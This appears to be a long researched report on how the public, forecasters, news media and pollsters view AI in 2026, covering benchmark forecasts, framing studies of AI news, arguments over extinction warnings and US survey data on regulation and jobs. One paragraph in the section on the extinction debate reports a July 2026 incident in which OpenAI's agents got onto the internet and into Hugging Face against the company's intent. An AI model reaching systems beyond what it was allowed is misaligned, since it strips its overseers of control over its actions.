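| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure | 41.3% | 82% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost perfect at unfamiliar puzzles but matched a professional on about one freelance project in five. Even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly three in five, so a client would have to check every project to find the good ones. Epoch AI tested six models, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main finding.

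In September, Marcus (2026) had predicted this kind of trouble in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expecting the model to do best where answers can be checked. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but could still struggle to work out what a user wanted.

But figures for these shortfalls also go out of date quickly. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later the top score was 41.3%. That rise is slower than the one on ARC-AGI-3 but still very fast, so anyone who cites the remaining gap as evidence that freelancers are safe should also say which month the figure comes from.

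### Do people underestimate AI?

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

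Todd's own forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Less than two years later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous of these problems.

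Most of the items Todd scored are benchmarks and company revenues, which have grown faster than the typical forecaster expected. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. They expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a partial counterexample. It reviewed a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and judged most of the medians good. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60%, which Epoch called fairly close to the result of 66.3%, but it later corrected the result to 72.6%, doubling the error. On a cybersecurity test, the median was 20 points too low. People who followed AI closely enough to forecast it a year ahead could evidently do well, but their large misses were underestimates, like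 everyone else's.

The public has been slower than experts and superforecasters to revise its expectations of AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a panel's ratings of how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale of past inventions where electricity is level 8. Between the first and eighth rounds, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

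Even so, the public is not complacent. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, though it is too early to know whether they are right. People can underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate how soon employers will act on it. They also seem able to fear AI without judging its abilities accurately. In the 2016 British survey, more than a third of respondents thought AI would destroy humanity, when the world's most famous AI system could only play Go.

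## How the news presents AI

Most people hear about AI's successes and failures from journalists, since few read benchmark reports. If old stories about machines still shape public opinion, they probably do so partly through the news. Researchers study that link with content analysis, but their results seem to conflict, with some finding coverage full of optimism and others finding it full of job losses. Much of this conflict arises because the teams counted different things.

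### How researchers count stories

For their content analysis *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles from January 2022 to September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. A language model then selected 8,924 that it judged to have AI as a central topic. On a test set of 100 articles labeled by people, this filter scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and irrelevant articles. Using only English-language outlets also affects the sample, since those in China write largely for foreigners.

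Studies of AI news also lose articles during collection. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) began with 921,057 links from six countries. Removing sites that only republish news or press releases left 178,172. The researchers could download only 31,252 of those, because many links were dead or behind paywalls. Their software found a harm from AI in 12,385 of the downloaded articles. The results describe free online news much better than they describe paid newspapers.

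To study how the news presents AI, researchers need categories. They can write a codebook, which defines each category for the people coding the articles. For example, it might tell them to mark "extinction" only if an article mentions the possible death of most or all people. Or they can use a topic model, software that groups words that tend to appear in similar contexts. The researchers then name each group, but the name may not fit everything in it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) labeled one group "X-risk Campaigns", after a common abbreviation for existential risk. Its closest terms included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", but also "originally appeared", which is probably left over from republished articles.

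Reading a sample of articles catches some of these problems. For *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), researchers sorted financial news into 18 topics and read 20 articles from each. In one topic, 18 of the 20 described a real or potential harm from AI, while none did in a topic about analysts' forecasts. The researchers kept every topic with at least five such articles, so up to 15 of the 20 sampled from a topic they kept could be irrelevant.

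Researchers also check whether two coders give the same answers. Suppose two students look for the extinction frame in 100 articles. One finds it in five and the other in six, but they have only two articles in common. They still agree on 93 of the 100, because neither marked 91 of them. Two people marking 5% and 6% of articles at random would agree on about 89.6%, so a statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far the students did better than chance:

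(0.93 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.33.

Perfect agreement would score 1, and many researchers want at least 0.7. These students would need a clearer definition before they counted anything.

Language models now do much of the coding of articles, and they also disagree with each other. Piper and Pearman asked two models for the moral of each article and a few keywords summing it up. Human raters judged 96% of one model's keywords and 82% of the other's to be at least moderately relevant. But the models' lists of the ten most common keywords overlapped only weakly, scoring 0.32 where identical lists would score 1. Two sensible readers can draw different morals from the same article, so comparisons between regions are more trustworthy than any exact percentage.

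Small error rates do the most damage when the frame is rare. Suppose 2% of articles really concern extinction, and software recognizes 95% of them and correctly rejects 95% of the others. It would report:

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

That is more than three times the true share. A passing remark also counts as much as a front-page investigation, unless the researchers weight them by length or prominence.

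### The standard frames

The usual list of frames for new technologies goes back to the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), they followed coverage from 1945 onward in television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns. One frame presented nuclear power as progress, another as a runaway force that people had released without understanding it, and a third as a devil's bargain, with benefits now and terrible harm later. Others concerned cost, energy independence, corporate accountability and gentler alternatives.

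The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet later adapted this work into a general list of frames for disputes about science. He renamed the runaway force "Pandora's box", which is also one of the two frames in the American panel survey by Brewer and colleagues. The headlines below are invented.

| Frame | What it emphasizes | Sample AI headline |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | Better lives | AI Finds Tumors That Doctors Miss |
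| Economic development | Growth and competitiveness | Chip Plant Will Help US Outrun China |
| Morality and ethics | Right and wrong | Should a Chatbot Comfort the Dying? |
| Scientific uncertainty | What experts know or dispute | Researchers Split Over Whether AI Can Reason |
| Pandora's box | Loss of control | Lab Insiders Fear They Can't Switch It Off |
| Public accountability | Who decides and who answers for harm | Who Checked the Software That Denied 9,000 Claims? |
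| Middle way | Compromise or an alternative path | Hospitals Let AI Draft, but Doctors Sign |
| Conflict and strategy | Who is winning politically | Senators Trade Insults as AI Bill Stalls |

Job loss has no separate row, probably because disputes over reactors and gene editing were seldom about employment. A coder could put an article about layoffs under economics, ethics or accountability, depending on its angle. Coders usually put the race frame under economic development, although an article about military AI fits badly there. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) proposes a looser scheme in which researchers find frames in the texts themselves and then sort them into four broad categories, including newness and evaluation.

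In framing studies, sample size matters as much as the list of frames. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) applies Nisbet's frames to 44 stories from Al Jazeera English, CNA and CNN. Each story makes up 2.3% of the sample, so a single coding decision could change which frame ranks first.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an analysis of New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They found that articles about AI remained more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, even as particular worries became more common. Anthis and colleagues summarize the study as finding growing concern about losing control of AI alongside growing hope for its benefits in areas such as health care. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, overstates the change when it describes the study as showing a move from largely optimistic coverage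 to more critical coverage.

Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho (2019) studied AI coverage in five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that business and technology were the main topics. Journalists mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically.

J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that industry largely set the agenda for British news coverage of AI in 2018. Nearly 60% of articles concerned a company's product, initiative or announcement, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of articles. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy.

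The Reuters Institute has defined the study's best-known figure, 33%, in two ways. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives it as the share of articles based on industry sources, while the institute's later piece gives it as the share of individual sources who came from industry. These are different quantities because one article can quote several executives. Either way, people from industry appeared nearly twice as often as academics.

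### The largest recent studies

Anthis and colleagues assembled by far the largest collection, 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from around the world. They identified the subjects covered and tracked how prominent each was over time, but did not sort the coverage by the frames that matter here. CARMA, which monitors the media for public relations clients, published two smaller studies that do track such narratives. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* summarizes the first, and *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) is the second. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers only headlines. For *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), De Leon, Griffin and colleagues, a group of Columbia University students, read 148 articles about AI and jobs.

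| Study | Texts | Places | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 articles | English-language papers worldwide | January 2018 to June 2024 |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | no list of countries | August 2024 to July 2025 |
| Allaham and colleagues | 12,385 articles describing harms | US, UK, India, Australia, Israel, South Africa | January 2022 to October 2024 |
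| CARMA's first study | 12,000 articles | 37 markets | 2025 |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles, plus 4,000 for comparison | North America, China, India, Middle East | January 2022 to September 2024 |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles | 45 markets | January to June 2026 |
| De Leon and colleagues | 148 articles | mainly US outlets | August 2025 to March 2026 |

Business dominates news coverage of AI. In CARMA's 2025 sample, companies' adoption of AI received nearly ten times as much attention as job disruption. Two of the five themes in the headline study concerned stocks and market growth. In early 2026, the leading narrative in Sanchis's sample was still AI as a "productivity miracle".

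How prominent job losses seem in AI news depends on which coverage is counted. They made up 13% of the objections to AI that Sanchis counted, behind general ethical concerns at 32% and ahead of monopoly power at 9%. Yet of the 148 articles that De Leon and colleagues read, 69 mainly presented AI as a replacement for workers and another 40 mixed replacement with assistance, for a total of 74%. Both findings can be right, because most AI news is about something other than employment, but journalists who do write about employment usually include the threat of replacement. A reader who seeks out articles about AI and work will therefore get a much gloomier impression than someone who skims the business pages.

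The race with China has become more prominent. Sanchis lists the "AI arms race" among the top four narratives of early 2026, along with productivity, the need for guardrails and AI as a trusted partner. She found that American export controls, chip supplies and the US-Iran war drew attention to the race.

None of these studies gives a separate figure for coverage of extinction. CARMA tracks "AI as an existential threat", but it was not among the top four. Allaham and colleagues put 20% of American articles about harms in a category for AI safety, failures and limitations. That category includes both the end of humanity and chatbots with weak safeguards, so 20% is closer to an upper limit for extinction than an estimate. Within it, right-leaning outlets tended to write about catastrophe and loss of control, while left-leaning ones tended to write about unreliable products. Every collection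 in the table ends by June 2026, before the burst of extinction coverage that September.

Studies disagree about the overall tone of coverage. CARMA classed 57% of articles as optimistic in 2025 and 47% in the first half of 2026. In the headline study, 18.3% of headlines were positive, 5.1% were negative and the rest were neutral. Two studies of leading newspapers found less hype than critics assume. *Disappointment or hype?* describes a cautious tone in three American dailies, and the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes similar findings from the US, the Netherlands and Brazil. Elite newspapers employ specialist reporters, while CARMA's 500 outlets publish a lot of routine business news, which may explain much of the difference in tone.

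North American coverage of AI is more cautionary than coverage elsewhere, but Piper and Pearman found that this is mostly true of the region's news in general. Their models rated 33.1% of North American articles about AI as negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. The share was even higher, at 40.8%, for North American articles that weren't mainly about AI.

Piper and Pearman also compared how often articles carried a cautionary moral. North America led by 15.1 percentage points, but by only 5.0 after they adjusted for tone. The adjustment may go too far, since an article about people harmed by AI is negative partly because it is cautionary. The comparison with other news is more convincing.

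These studies give only modest support to the idea that news stories about AI take their plots from folklore. Anthis and colleagues found groups of words about dystopia and Isaac Asimov's novels in the newspapers, and about *RoboCop* and *The Terminator* on Twitter. CARMA's 16 narratives include "AI will replace you" and "AI is out of control", but none is a contest between one person and a machine. Matches such as Lee Sedol's clearly produce that kind of story for a week or two, but such stories seem to be a small part of everyday coverage, which is mostly about company announcements.

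### Who supplies the stories

News stories about AI often quote executives and others in the technology industry. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in Sanchis's sample from 2026. They generated the most positive coverage and were among the sources the public trusted least.

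News articles rarely quote workers, even when the articles are about their jobs. De Leon and colleagues found that 117 of the 148 articles quoted no affected worker. Technology executives were a source in 55 articles, economists or other researchers in 53, and affected workers in 25. The sample is small, and some of the articles came from consultancies and think tanks that would seldom interview workers, but Bloomberg included a worker's voice in only one of its 19 articles and the New York Times in only three of its 18.

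In Entman's terms, seventy percent of the articles offered a problem and perhaps a cause, but no remedy. An article like that could leave a reader worried without suggesting anything to demand from a politician or an employer. The policies that did appear were mostly ways to help people who had already lost their jobs, such as retraining or a universal basic income. Journalists rarely mentioned rules about how an employer may introduce AI.

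Unions, campaign groups and artists were the most negative voices in CARMA's 2025 study, so their scarcity in coverage probably makes it more positive. They do get attention when they act. The 2023 Hollywood strike was prominent enough to form its own topic in the newspapers that Anthis and colleagues studied, with "residuals", "unions" and "strike" among its terms. Unlike a survey of occupations, a strike gives reporters named people, an opponent, a deadline and a list of demands.

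The story of an AI race comes mostly from politicians. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the US rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and said the technology's official name would now be "Super Intelligence". Merchant pointed out in his newsletter that the original name was also a sales device. The computer scientist John McCarthy admitted in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" when he needed money for a summer study.

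It is less clear whether a story's sources determine its tone. *Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. But reporters may also leave out outside critics when the news is minor and positive, such as a product update.

### Whom the extinction story serves

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI thinks there is a decent chance their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Researchers still employed at both companies publicly agreed with him, and two more people quit AI companies over safety. News organizations from the Guardian to Fox News covered the warning.

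In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), Merchant argues that warnings of human extinction from AI work as "doom marketing". A product that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so the warnings impress investors, customers and governments. They also shift blame to AI, although people program and direct the systems that carry out surveillance, hack companies and replace workers.

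Other critics made similar arguments that autumn. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who predict catastrophe are claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The magazine illustrated the article with a still from *Terminator 2*. Serazio (2026) also describes doom warnings as a sales pitch in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, written for Fortune's business readers. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption takes attention away from data centers and military AI.

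These critics claim that warnings help the companies sell and that warnings draw attention away from present harms. The two claims need different evidence.

CARMA's figures are evidence against a strong version of the first claim, that fear is the AI industry's main sales pitch. Chief executives were consistently the most optimistic group in the news, though CARMA's sample includes executives whose companies only buy AI, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic, the company that talks most about danger, received 4% of the coverage given to AI companies in 2025, while OpenAI received 22%, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Anthropic became much more visible in early 2026, but Sanchis attributes this to its clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI. Warnings may still persuade investors in private, which a study of newspapers could not detect.

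A researcher could test the second claim by counting weekly articles about data centers, layoffs and extinction in the same newspapers before and after Coxon resigned. If extinction coverage crowds out the rest, articles about data centers and layoffs should have fallen while those about extinction rose, after accounting for other news. Merchant acknowledges that the effect could be the opposite. He thinks the extinction warning reached a mass audience partly because people were already angry about data centers and the companies' conduct, and that it may help the movement against them.

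In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) extend the criticism to the protesters. They argue that "AI" can refer to a chatbot, a camera that recognizes faces, a research field, a data center or an imagined superintelligence. In their view, people who march against all of these at once make them look like a single agent with a will of its own, which is how the companies' marketing presents them. They call the result an unusual moral panic because the people raising the alarm sell the product, whereas in classic cases officials and newspapers stir up fear of a marginal group.

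Their best example is the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs most useful for climate modeling or tracking wildlife are mostly small predictive ones, while the large language models driving data center construction use far more energy. Because both are called AI, the usefulness of the small programs improves the reputation of the large models.

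Luccioni and LaCroix also cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" presented a company's security failure as a quirk of the technology. People who worry about losing control of AI could accept this criticism and hold OpenAI responsible, but still see the incident as support for their view, because the agents did something OpenAI had not intended.

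Two parts of Luccioni and LaCroix's argument are weaker. They conclude that policy aimed at "AI" must fail, because laws in different countries define it differently and no definition picks out one kind of technology. But "drugs" and "vehicles" are also mixed groups, and laws regulate them by adding narrower rules for each type. The European Union's AI Act does something similar when it assigns stricter duties to particular uses, including some in the workplace. Their own account also describes protests that led San Francisco, New York State and Thailand to temporarily halt data center construction, so vague slogans evidently don't prevent protesters from making specific demands.

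Those who believe the danger is real reply to these critics that a company can profit from a true warning. A firm's admission that its product is dangerous is normally good evidence, because the firm has nothing to gain from it, as tobacco companies would have gained nothing by announcing that cigarettes kill. The evidence is weaker for AI, because calling a system dangerous implies that it is powerful, which helps to sell it. That is a reason to discount what a chief executive says at a fundraising meeting, but it applies much less to people who resign or to academics with no stake in an AI laboratory.

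The idea that AI could be dangerous is older than the companies now building it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, nevertheless calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with 100 prominent AI figures chosen by Time magazine in 2023. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the prominent figures talked more about regulation. The public may not have needed executives to prompt that fear, since films could have taught it long before.

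None of this shows that the danger is large. The size of the danger depends on how capable AI systems become and how well people can control them, which content analysis can't measure. An idea's age and its believers' sincerity are weak evidence for it, and a company's profits are weak evidence against it.

Some writers think warnings of extinction weaken AI companies' political position, contrary to what the critics claim. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and objects to leaving such power with private companies. By this argument, a chief executive who warns of extinction gives the public a reason to take the product away. The warning helps the companies only if governments respond by funding and trusting them, and would hurt them if governments responded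 with a ban or public control.

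## What surveys say people want

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the government to do more about it. Pollsters put the majority anywhere from about six in ten to nine in ten, largely because they ask different questions.

### The autumn 2026 polls

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

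Respondents also rated possible goals for the government. About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Because each goal sounds desirable on its own, the order is more informative than the percentages.

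Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The interviews took place soon after the burst of extinction warnings in September. The headline figure of 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. It doesn't show how many people expect a catastrophe, because someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred could honestly choose "somewhat concerned".

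It is also unclear whether the warnings raised that fear, because Quinnipiac's release for its previous AI poll, in March, reported no question about survival. Both polls asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share answering "more harm" was 55% in March and 53% in September, so the coverage apparently did not make people gloomier about AI in general. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

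*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in early October that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. If Navigator interviewed 1,000 people each time, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points, so the rise is probably real but could be small.

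Two other pollsters recorded modest increases. The share telling Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, compares the center's polls of 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The share saying the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, but the 95% interval for that change runs from −2.1 to +7.2 points, so opinion may not have changed.

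Opinion on data centers moved much faster. Opposition to building new ones locally rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg polls. Most respondents took part in both polls, so a change in who answered cannot explain the jump. People may find it easier to form a view on a particular building that affects its neighbors than on regulation in general.

### How the question changes the answer

Two polls from early 2026 come close to a controlled comparison of question wording. Annenberg asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and 65% said too little. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,397 adults as Annenberg was finishing. It asked whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it was not.

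In Annenberg's survey, 26% chose the middle answer, whereas only 13% told Quinnipiac that the government was doing enough. Another 13% gave Quinnipiac no opinion, compared with about 1% at Annenberg. Excluding people with no opinion widens the gap to 85% for Quinnipiac against 66% for Annenberg. People who are fairly content, or who haven't thought about the subject, seem to choose a middle answer when one is offered. The comparison is imperfect because Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and Annenberg mostly used online questionnaires.

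Stronger wording reduces support. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 59% preferred strict regulation and 25% preferred minimal regulation. In September, 91% told Quinnipiac that it was very or somewhat important for the US to establish guardrails. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary code to a licensing system, so almost anyone can support them.

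| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, 2026 | Strict or minimal regulation | 59% strict |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More or less regulation | 66% more |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | What the government has done to regulate AI | 68% too little |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Whether the government is doing enough | 74% not enough |
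| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | The importance of guardrails | 91% important |

The 86% support for independent safety standards is the most informative of the high figures, because the question included both a policy and a drawback. But the drawback was a delay to AI companies' work, which few people would count as a loss to themselves. By September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

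A "too fast" answer also doesn't show what people want done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is 13 points higher than the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. This may be because Quinnipiac's stop option came with a justification, while AP-NORC asked only about speed.

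The organization paying for a poll also influences its questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In this survey of 2,000 adults, nearly two-thirds favored an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. About half that share chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll a year later, where people could choose slowing down instead.

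The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a trade group of technology companies, reports that 75% of registered voters want a single national policy on AI development. In early 2026, Annenberg asked a more neutral question: whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Many of the voters in TechNet's poll may simply like the sound of one policy for the whole country, though a lobbyist could cite its figure as public support for overriding state AI laws.

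### Safety or a lead over China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would hand the lead in AI to China. Americans care about the lead when a pollster asks about it alone. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important that the US be the world leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. TechNet found that 69% were concerned that other countries were moving faster.

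In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz describes a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if they might cost the US its lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even at that risk. Voters also cared about the competition, since majorities in the firm's March 2025 survey favored keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

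Other pollsters found larger majorities with vaguer trade-offs, which used words such as "safety" and "careful" that few people want to oppose. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred moving rapidly to stay ahead of China. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% ranked safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% chose innovation, according to IBTimes' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

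The forced choice assumes that strict rules would mean losing the lead. A voter who doubts this gives up nothing by choosing the rules. A harder test would describe a definite loss, such as China having better military AI within two years, and repeat the question. The published results are good evidence that people still want rules when AI is framed as a race, but they cannot show what people would accept after an actual setback.

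Some answers about China are hard to interpret. Annenberg asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China". Forty-three percent expected a negative impact, 5% a positive one, and 30% were not sure. A negative impact could mean the US falls behind or the rivalry becomes more dangerous, and those two fears support opposite policies.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

People are much more likely to expect AI to take jobs in general than to expect it to take their own. This gap goes back at least to 2017, when *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reported on a Pew survey of 4,135 adults. Seventy-seven percent thought it realistic that robots and computers might one day do many of the jobs people do now. Only 30% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that their own job would be mostly done by machines within their lifetime, and 7% thought it very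 likely.

Quinnipiac University (2026) has published the best recent trend, because it repeated its questions word for word.

| Quinnipiac question | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities for people (all adults) | no figure | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers) | 24% | 21% | 30% |

Both kinds of worry grew between 2025 and 2026, and the gap between them widened from 35 points to 40. The one-year increase in workers' concern for their own jobs is too large to be chance, but that concern has risen only six points since 2023, barely more than the sampling error in comparing two groups of about 800 workers. The 30% of workers now concerned is still far above the 8% who felt threatened by automation in Harris's 1965 poll, although the questions differ. In Gallup's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the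 number of American jobs rose similarly, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

Workers who expect AI to reduce jobs overall but worry little about their own are not necessarily fooling themselves. If everyone expected AI to eliminate one job in five, all of them would tell a pollster that jobs will decrease, but each could reasonably put their own risk at 20% and say they were not very concerned. People also know the difficult details of their own work, such as calming an upset customer, but know other people's jobs only in outline. This could make them more accurate about their own risk, or too confident.

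In Pew's 2017 survey, 6% of adults said they had already lost a job, pay or hours to automation. Of the workers in that group, 57% expected machines to take over their current job or profession, compared with 28% of other workers.

Question wording also affects how many workers say they are worried. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 41% of employed people were worried in early 2026 about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Quinnipiac's 30% came from the same weeks, but its question mentioned only a job becoming obsolete. A survey that also asked about lower pay or duller tasks might well find even more worried workers.

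Some people worry about both. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that job losses, including his own, were his main concern about AI. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night.

### Party, age and AI use

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want more regulation of AI, but Democrats are consistently more worried about it. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll for the Economist.

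| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | no figure | 54% |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (CBS News) | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |

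The figures for independents are the least reliable. In Annenberg's early 2026 survey, 72% of independents said "too little" according to the press release, but 61% according to the full tables. The two documents sorted the same respondents into parties differently.

When people say the government has done too little, their answers may partly reflect their opinion of the current government. In May, 52% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats told CBS News that US policy would make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Under a Democratic president, some Democrats might be less dissatisfied and some Republicans more dissatisfied. But AI is not yet as partisan as other subjects. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better than President Trump, and the gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% said they trusted neither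 party to do a good job on AI.

Older people are more likely to say AI is moving too fast. In a May poll for the Economist, 79% of adults aged 65 or over said so, compared with 71% of all adults, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Younger people seem more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs, though polls disagree. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 on) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest generation. In Annenberg's summer poll, 69% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, compared with 50% of those aged 65 or over. In the CBS News poll, by contrast, people under 30 were the least likely of any age group to expect fewer jobs, at 57%. Sampling error alone can hardly explain the 24-point gap with Quinnipiac. CBS used an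 opt-in online panel, where careless answers from young members are a known problem, so the other two polls are probably more accurate.

Young people are less worried about their own jobs. About a third of employed under-30s told Annenberg that they feared losing their job or hours to AI, compared with nearly half of workers aged 30 to 49. This is surprising, because the Stanford payroll study found losses among workers aged 22 to 25. One explanation is that a 24-year-old bartender doesn't expect to stay in the job, and so would lose little if a machine took it. A survey of workers also leaves out people who couldn't get hired.

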